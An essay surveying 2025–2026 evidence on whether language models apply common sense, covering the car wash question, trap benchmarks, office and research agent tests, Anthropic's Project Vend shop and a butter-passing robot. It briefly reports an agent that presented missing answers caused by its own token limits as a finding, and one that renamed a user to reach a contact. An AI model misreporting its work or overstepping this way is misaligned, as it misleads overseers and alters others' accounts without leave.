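Once a variation of the puzzle has been stated and everyone agrees on what it means, it is a bounded informatic situation. Solving it shows that a system can search and keep track, skills people also need in open situations, but not that it can tell what matters. A failure to keep track is more informative than a success, because a system that loses count of six travellers will also lose count of a family's luggage. But a failure with five pairs and a boat that holds three may show only that the search is hard, as people also find it.

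How easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that o1 placed among the top 500 American students in a mathematics olympiad qualifier, while models have trouble counting the characters in a word.

McCarthy's most revealing variations need almost no search. A person who hears that there is a bridge stops thinking about the boat, and one who hears about the hats ignores them. These consequences are obvious only to someone who knows what bridges and hats are for and can see whether they matter here. If a model recites the eleven crossings after reading about a bridge, the length of the search can't explain the failure. Apple's puzzles don't test this kind of knowledge, because they require only the rules in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and they warned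 that the puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning.

Even the bridge variation is easier than a real river crossing, because the bridge is in the puzzle's wording. Six real travellers would want an adviser who asked whether there was a bridge nearby and whether the boat leaked, even though the dunce was a nuisance as a puzzle solver. Apple's simulator checks lists of moves, so it cannot score such questions.

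## Why do language models miss conditions that nobody states?

A question that spread in February 2026 suggested that language models often overlook unstated conditions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces it to a Mastodon post. The writer wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

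Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one service, put the car wash question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose "drive", the right answer. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Of the 530 answers, 106 were right, or 20 per cent. At that rate a single round should produce 10 or 11 right answers, which matches the first round. Luck partly decided which models gave them. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, was right in the first round and wrong in all ten later ones.

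The usual reason for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Sonar had chosen "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It later repeated this argument but concluded that one should walk. Some wrong answers mentioned that the car had to go through the wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the wash was automatic and the car had to go through it, and then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

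### Would people do better?

Opper also had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure and points out that the participants had two buttons and no time to think. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain all the errors, though. Random clicks are right half the time, so 57 per cent of the participants would have had to click at random to produce that many errors. The short distance probably misled some people too.

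People do much better when they take their time. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked trained raters to judge 100 everyday scenarios with a similar hidden condition, and about 96 per cent of the ratings were consistent with it. That figure is too high for a human baseline because the researchers kept only the scenarios on which raters agreed. The human score for the car wash question under fair conditions is probably between the two figures.

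Other critics blamed the wording. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that the question never says where the car is, and one suggested that it might be a toy car. These objections resemble those of McCarthy's dunce, who wanted to cross the river by helicopter. The question implies that the car is with its owner, who could not drive it to the car wash if it were already there, and listeners work this out without noticing.

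In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that such challenges test whether a model can tell what a user means, and that people would go crazy if a model always asked them to clarify. This describes the difficulty well, but it makes the question a fairer test of common sense. Her colleague Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" switched off. Opper's results fit this only loosely, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never was.

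### Stating the goal before the answer

Jo tested which system prompts, the text that developers place before a user's question, would make a model answer correctly. After changing the distance to 100 metres, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. One prompt told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, a scheme people use to prepare for job interviews. Another supplied facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway.

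Jo ran a second study in March on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the same scheme on its own and inside the long system prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program.

| Model | System prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Structured scheme | 17 of 20 |
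| Sonnet 4.5 | Structured scheme and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Structured scheme | 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scheme inside the long prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scheme inside the long prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

The scheme gave Sonnet 4.5 no new information, yet it helped far more than the facts did. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the task before it answered. In all 17 correct answers, the task it wrote was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must get there, that text is part of the input for every later token.

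The second study's results are less clear. Jo did not run Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model as well as the scheme. The long prompt had more than 60 lines, told the model that it was a candidate in a job interview, and included instructions such as "Lead with specifics". Jo argues that such instructions made the model answer first and reason afterwards. In one trial outside the main experiment, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the scheme, concluded that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

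That reply fits the explanation well. But none of the 20 answers with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so in those cases the model seems not to have reached the condition. The long prompt also asked for 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for reasoning, and Jo did not test the effect of order separately. The safest conclusion is that instructions unrelated to cars can take the same model, with the same scheme, from always right to always wrong.

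### One hundred brainteasers

We can't tell from a single question how widespread the problem is. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions of 20 kinds, each with an obvious but wrong answer. One is whether someone whose internet connection has failed should google the solution or phone the provider. Another is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired.

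Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models, at 80.3 per cent, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored lowest, at 39.7 per cent. The average on the five car wash-type questions was 40 per cent, with GPT-4o getting none right and Claude Opus 4.6 getting 73 per cent. Extended thinking, the models' reasoning mode, added about three percentage points overall, less than Hay's remark would suggest.

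These figures are rough. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Each kind of question therefore has 15 answers per model, so one answer changes the score by 6.7 percentage points. Tang did not test any people, so the claim that any adult would find the questions trivial rests on Tang's judgment.

### Sand in a funnel

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a much larger collection of 1,145 items. Each item asks for a plan or a calculation that depends on something impossible, hidden among prices, distances and times. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in an ordinary funnel with an open outlet, carrying at most eight kilograms per trip at eight yuan a trip. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel. The table gives the four kinds of trap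 and the best score any of the 12 models achieved on each.

| Kind of trap | Items | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 52.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Unsuitable environment | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field | 45.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Impossible timing or biology | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise the mark of a past exam | 62.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
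| Wrong kind of thing for the rules | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens | 63.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

To pass an item, a model had to identify the impossibility and decline to produce the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 54.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5, eight of the 12 models scored below 30, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8.

These rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept items that had made a model fail, which makes low scores likely. Language models generated many candidate items from examples by experts, and a pool of four strong models tried to solve them. If a solver avoided the trap in an item, another model rewrote the item to hide the trap better. The team kept up to five of the versions of each idea that were most successful at making the solvers fail, and retested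 them to make sure the failures weren't flukes.

The marking was also strict. Suppose a model says that the supermarket won't accept tokens, then calculates that the goods would cost 250 yuan in cash after the discount. Most shoppers would find that helpful, but the marking instructions could easily count it as falling for the trap. The scores therefore mix two abilities, noticing that something is impossible and refusing to do the task. GLM-5.1 passed 27.1 per cent of the items, and in another 44.0 per cent it raised the problem early but did the task anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same on 13.5 per cent of the items.

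Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2 per cent of the cases in which it recognized the trap. But their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognized the trap and refused. Among all answers that raised the problem early, GLM-5.1 complied in 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 20 per cent.

The items contained six numbers on average. When an item had more numbers, models avoided the trap less often and more often noticed it only after starting on the arithmetic. This held for all four kinds of trap. The comparison is between different items, so those with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

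Li and colleagues give cleaner evidence that a prominent detail leads models to miss the unstated condition, because they varied the detail within the same scenario. For example, the car wash might be 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. Across 19 scenarios, average accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 and then to 84.3 per cent as the misleading detail became weaker.

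### When the condition no longer applies

A model can answer "drive" because it understands that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to say "drive" anyway. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues also asked about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. They studied seven models whose weights anyone can download in detail, measuring how much more probable "walk" was than "drive" as the immediate answer. They did this at 14 distances from ten metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the car wash with a coffee shop.

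A car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so a model that understood this condition would prefer driving at every distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop. The condition only weakened that preference. Qwen3-32B began to favour driving at five kilometres for coffee and at two kilometres for washing the car. GPT-OSS-120B always favoured driving to the car wash, but it only slightly favoured walking even when the coffee was ten metres away. When Opper let the same model give a reason, it was right one time in ten.

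Li and colleagues then tested ten models, including several commercial ones, on their 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differed by a few words at most. For example, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes it sensible to carry the object by hand. The models respected the hidden condition in 80 to 100 per cent of their answers when it applied, but they also acted as though it applied in 12 to 39 per cent of their answers when it didn't, compared with 10 per cent for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition but wrongly applied one in 18 per cent of the other cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions best, slightly better than the raters.

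The models still missed conditions of the car wash type more than any others. They respected these in 73 per cent of answers, compared with at least 92 per cent for other types, though two of the ten models had no trouble with any type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

Prompts also look less effective when tested on pairs of this kind. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first did not help it respect real ones, and made it imagine conditions about five percentage points more often. Only one of 12 model-prompt combinations gave a reliable improvement, of about four points. Jo never tested the structured scheme on a question where walking is right, so a general bias towards driving could have produced the same score. But that seems unlikely for Sonnet 4.6,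 since all 100 of its answers mentioned that the car had to be there.

Results for later models are harder to interpret. In Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose to take the car. But the new wording asked whether to walk or "take my car", which makes the right answer easier to find, and Sonar Pro's reply cited the original test. Danilevsky says that models have learned the viral example from Reddit. The blogger chorrocks reports in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that most systems still failed a similar question in spring 2026. None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra or other models from the autumn, so they don't show whether the problem persists in the best models.

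### Having knowledge and applying it

Models might miss an unstated condition because they don't know it or because they don't apply what they know. Reporting bias gives some reason to expect ignorance, since few people write that a car has to be present to be washed. But most of the evidence suggests that models have the knowledge and don't apply it. After each wrong answer, Jo asked Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Without the structured scheme, the model corrected itself at least 95 per cent of the time. The question was leading, but it supplied no facts. People make the same mistake, as 28.5 per cent answered wrongly in Rapidata's results, though they surely know how a car wash works.

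Wu and colleagues tried to settle this question for SaliTrap. They took the cases in which four of the models had raised the problem but carried on anyway, and asked again in three ways. With a mild hint that the task might be impossible, the models passed 60 to 99 per cent of these cases. They passed 90 to 99 per cent when told outright that the question was a trap, and 90 to 97 per cent when the task was removed and they were asked only whether the impossible step was possible.

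They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. However, the test included only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it must have had the knowledge. The test left out cases in which a model never raised the problem and may have lacked the knowledge. For DeepSeek-R1, these far outnumbered the cases tested.

In a more convincing experiment, the same team told models to check, before answering, whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements, without saying what might be wrong. The share of items that GLM-5.1 carried out without objection fell from 27.1 to 0.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share fell from 43.0 to 5.0 per cent. GLM-5.1's pass rate, which counts only responses with the right explanation, rose from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent. Every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so some of the new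 objections may reflect a general tendency to object. But a model would probably not have found the right explanation so much more often if it had lacked the knowledge.

McCarthy's requirement is that a system apply what it knows. If a system knows what a car wash does but recalls it only when somebody asks about the car, the person asking has to decide what is relevant. A general instruction to check the requirements leaves more of that decision to the model, so the large improvement it produced is encouraging. But a reasoner also has to ignore conditions that don't matter, which is the other half of the qualification problem, and the same kind of instruction made GPT-5.4 slightly worse at that.

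Li's measurements also suggest why models fail even when they have the relevant knowledge. In the seven models examined, the need to have the car at the car wash counted as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. It makes sense to weigh reasons such as saving fuel and avoiding a long walk against each other. But having the car there is a precondition for washing it, so a short distance can't outweigh it.

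## How do language models do in open-ended work?

Open-ended work is the closest thing to a direct test of McCarthy's requirement. The person who asked about the car wash had already described the situation, so a model only had to notice what the description implied. An agent working for hours on a loosely described job starts with little more than a goal. It must find out which facts matter to that goal, and it may learn halfway through that one of them has changed. McCarthy's shopper was in this position when she remembered her son's flight.

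### Why the proofs of 2026 count for less

AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of them, the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by lines, if no single line is the only link between two parts of the network, one can choose closed loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. Mathematicians had worked on it since the 1970s.

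Although this problem is hard, it is a bounded informatic situation. The problem statement determines which facts are relevant, and a line has no properties except the points it joins, so no unexpected fact about a line can affect the answer.

Mathematicians do have to judge what is relevant, because a proof may depend on a theorem from a distant field. A system that picks the right theorem out of thousands does something like what Bar-Hillel thought no program could do, so the proofs are some evidence about McCarthy's requirement. But a system can also try one theorem after another until a proof checker accepts the result. That kind of check would not have caught Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the earth, because the mistake was in what he left out of his calculation from the start.

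According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but most people who use a computer at work couldn't begin a FrontierMath problem.

### An office with simulated colleagues

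One early test of ordinary work took place in an imaginary software company. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, gave agents 175 tasks there, in areas such as programming, personnel and finance. The agents used the company's internal websites for projects, code, files and chat, and language models played the other employees. Each task had several checkpoints, and an agent that didn't finish could still earn up to half the marks:

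`score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)`

An agent that reached three of four equal checkpoints therefore scored 0.375. In the first version of the paper, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24 per cent of the tasks and scored 34 per cent with partial credit. A later version added newer models, and the best of these completed 30 per cent.

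Xu and colleagues blamed some of the failures on a lack of common sense. An agent that had to write its answers to a file ending in ".docx" produced plain text, though an office worker would infer from the name that the boss wanted a Word document. Another asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and stopped as though it had finished. Marcus and Davis's striking example of an agent that renamed a user so that it could talk to the right person also comes from this study. Other failures were more mundane, such as being unable to close a pop-up window. The examples support the explanation, but they don't show what share of the failures common sense would have prevented.

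These results are now out of date. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a harder test from the end of 2026, in which 18 models had to follow an organisation's rules and handle changing responsibilities over simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, completing 69.6 per cent of the workdays. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 per cent, and 13 of the other 16 models completed less than 20 per cent.

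The designers of a simulated office decide what the company contains, including what can go wrong. The agent doesn't know these limits, so it still has to find out what matters, but it will never meet a problem the designers didn't think of. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses Xu's office because it was closer to real applications than other tests were. It was closer, but it is still some way from an office with people in it.

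### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, the organisation that analysed OpenAI's losses, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on each task, most of them in software, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then gives the same tasks to the models and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

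`P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)`

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about four hours and 49 minutes in November 2025. METR (2026) then revised its tasks and software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

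The length of task that one can safely hand to a model is shorter than its horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, but METR estimated that it succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 27 minutes. If the model had a fixed chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, it would have reached 80 per cent at 93 minutes. The estimate is much lower, so something besides length must have caused many of the failures, and some short tasks were hard for the model.

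The estimates also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, and nearly all the progress of 2025 fell in that range. Most of the two-to-four-hour tasks were cybersecurity exercises, so a company that trained its model on similar exercises could raise the model's horizon a good deal without making it better at anything else.

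The larger limitation for McCarthy's purposes is that METR's tasks come with instructions and an automatic check. The results show that agents can stay on course for a long time, which open-ended work requires. But the length of a task doesn't measure how open-ended it is. A bounded problem can take a person eight hours, and McCarthy's shopper saw in a moment that the flight mattered.

### Games without instructions

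ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test is a set of small games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to work them out by trying actions and watching what changes. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

That figure made the models look more helpless than they were, because the score rewards economy as well as success. Under the rule at launch, a model that needed 100 actions for a level that took a person ten got (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level. Still, the gap was enormous, and within eight months it had mostly closed:

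| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider's models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | not reported |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

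The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for using the higher score to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between steps. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

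The adapted score is a fair measure of what the model can do when its memory works, because neither harness gives the answers away and a person playing the games would not have to forget everything but a few notes. But the standard harness happens to test something McCarthy cared about. To decide what to write down, a player must judge what will matter before knowing the rules, and GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower under that condition.

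ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra solved the games and found that it wrote the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Marcus and Davis had wanted researchers to build such representations into AI systems, but this trained network produced them without anyone supplying the axioms. This is better evidence of a usable world model than the probes of small networks, at least for worlds the size of these games.

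The worlds in ARC-AGI-3 are small, however. Everything that can matter in a game is on the screen, and the player never needs to know about things like janitors or airlines. The player has to discover which of the visible things matter, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model thinks of something it hasn't been shown.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most useful work can't be checked automatically, unlike a formal proof or a video game. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements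 on average. They count all of those tasks as failures because a manager would have sent the work back.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. This resembles the car wash error, because GPT-6 Astra surely knew that a model needs enough tokens to answer but did not consider whether that explained the missing answers.

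Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still designed a chart with far too much in it. It did pass one task, making an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now leaves part of that work to the model. In November, Hong (2026) tested the newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* They scored highest on Epoch's index of general ability, but neither they nor the four other models tested met the standard for an employee.

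Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 per cent when the index came out to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Claude Fable 5, in mid-2026. Among the early failures, 45.6 per cent involved work below professional quality and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete deliveries. Some of these agents probably failed because they lacked skill with design software, not common sense.

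Research is even more open-ended, because the researcher has to decide what is worth trying. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a group called CRUX gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them, and the original papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright.

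This is a clever design because the answers were not online for a model to copy, but it covers only two cases. The markers also knew their own findings, which might make them harsh on a different approach. No human newcomer attempted the same questions in six days for comparison.

### Anthropic's shop

Running a shop is open-ended work with a result that is easy to check, because anyone can see whether the shop makes money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, an experiment that put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office chat system. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month and lost money.

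Many of Claudius's mistakes were failures to see what mattered. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a pack of soft drinks that cost 15 dollars online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold cans of Coke Zero for three dollars beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept selling them after a customer mentioned this. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When someone pointed that out, it announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days.

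In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5), better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic found that the chief executive helped little but procedures helped a lot, particularly one that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. This matches the results on unstated conditions, where a general instruction to check the requirements made models apply what they already knew.

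Procedures cover only the situations their writers foresaw. An employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions it would buy in January. Both agents were keen until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. On another occasion, after someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at ten dollars an hour, below California's minimum wage. A human shopkeeper might well not know about the onion law, but few would forget that minimum wages exist.

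### Is the gap widening?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. The claim rests partly on CRUX's research test. A plausible explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and developers can produce millions of rewards where a program can check the answer. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect institutions more than capability to set the pace of its effects.

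The evidence that the gap between checkable tests and open-ended work is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Open-ended performance has been rising too, with the success rate on freelance projects going up about sixfold between the first results and mid-2026, and Epoch has handed over one of its own tasks to AI. CRUX's *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, a job with many steps besides writing code. The agent needed one manual intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable, and at one point lost track of where it had stored some credentials. Scores on checkable tests cannot go above 100 per cent, so the measured gap will shrink if open-ended performance keeps rising as those scores approach the limit.

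Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues the opposite from experience. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds areas where it is far worse than people, but says its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Test results from autumn 2026 are similarly uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering, which is among the easier kinds of work to check. How easily a task can be checked therefore doesn't fully predict how well a model does it.

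McCarthy's distinction is also separate from whether a result can be checked. The shop's profit is as easy to check as a proof, but nobody could list in advance all the facts that would affect it. Developers could in principle train an agent on the profits of many simulated shops. That might close the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe for shopkeeping, but the agent might still be unable to cope with an onion law that none of the simulations contained.

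### A robot that passes the butter

Mollick's definition leaves out the physical world, where McCarthy set most of his examples, from driving to the airport to finding a pocket knife by touch. In robots that use language models, the language model usually decides what to do, and another network turns each decision into movements.

Robots' movements have become quite reliable on familiar jobs. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had folded laundry for more than two hours in a home that was new to them and made espresso for 13 hours, though an espresso bar changes little in that time.

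In October 2025, Andon Labs tested decision-making separately in an experiment called Butter-Bench. A language model controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office, and a person asked it to pass the butter. The model had to find a delivery, infer from a marking such as "keep refrigerated" which bag probably held the butter, notice if the person had moved, and wait until somebody had picked the butter up. The best model succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while people steering the same robot averaged 95 per cent. The models struggled most with planning a route in several stages and understanding people. Models with further training for robotics did no better.

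Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. The robot is a vacuum cleaner, so the errand needs no dexterity, and it needs almost no expert knowledge. It is difficult because the person may have left the room and nobody has told the robot to look.

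## What evidence would settle the question?

People steering the robot in Butter-Bench averaged 95 per cent, which gives a clear standard for human-level performance on that task. Intelligence in general has no such clear standard, and some of the dispute about language models is about what the standard should be.

### Has AI already cleared the bar?

In February 2026, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and data science argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) began with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They required sufficient breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and sufficient depth, meaning good performance within those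 domains. They set no exact threshold, and they would judge a machine as we judge each other, by its conversation and its solutions to problems.

Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the authors' university, writes that a machine need not be perfect, master every subject, think as humans do or surpass them to have human-level intelligence. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers: passing for a person in conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and revolutionary science. They concluded that the best models had reached the first two.

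The conversation tier is weaker evidence than it looks. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the real humans. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have chosen both about equally often, so the result must have depended partly on how they expected a person to sound.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that Chen and colleagues weakened the definition. They prefer Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to McCarthy's account of common sense. Their claim that models struggle with long tasks is now dated, since by late 2026 the best models often finished a day's software work. Their objection to benchmarks remains stronger,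 because even a very hard olympiad is a bounded problem.

The comment's most important passage for McCarthy's requirement answers the complaint that language models have no goals of their own. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers, quotes it. Chen and colleagues grant that the models don't act unprompted but say that intelligence doesn't require it. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when people consulted it. But even an oracle that was always right wouldn't help McCarthy's shopper unless she had already thought to ask about her son's flight, so she would still be deciding which facts mattered. A model could therefore meet the comment's standard without meeting McCarthy's.

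Other critics deny that behaviour alone could ever be enough. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, but that we do have one for a language model, since its developers trained it to predict tokens. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. He says that general intelligence in machines is possible in principle, but a machine's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour, so it is hard to see how any machine could pass. Researchers also couldn't tell from the mechanism whether a model would advise walking to the car wash, so they had to ask it.

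The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, raised the older objection that a large enough table of stored replies could respond to any typed input as a person would, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This is a sound objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. It matters less to McCarthy's requirement, because whoever filled in the table would have to foresee every situation that anyone might describe. Any table that people could actually build would fail in new situations.

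### An ordinary person, an expert or everyone?

The phrase "human level" also leaves open which humans to compare against. Matching the average person is a low bar in olympiad mathematics but a high one in everyday tasks such as passing the butter. Using an expert instead raises the bar in one field and leaves it about the same elsewhere.

The highest bar compares the machine with all people together, so it must match whoever is best at each task. Nobody meets this standard. If ten skills were unrelated, the chance that one person was in the top tenth at all of them would be one in ten billion, and about eight billion people are alive. Real skills tend to go together, so the true odds are better, but a machine that met the standard would be far beyond any individual.

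Groups do better than individuals even on easy questions. In Opper's poll, 71.5 per cent of people answered the car wash question correctly. If nine such people answered independently, the majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time. A benchmark that uses the majority answer of several people as its human score therefore compares the model with a group rather than an individual.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that people and machines can be measured on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, which fits the test results of 2026 well. For McCarthy's purposes, however, the ordinary person is the right standard, because he described an ability that shoppers and travellers have, and expertise in mathematics does not make up for lacking it.

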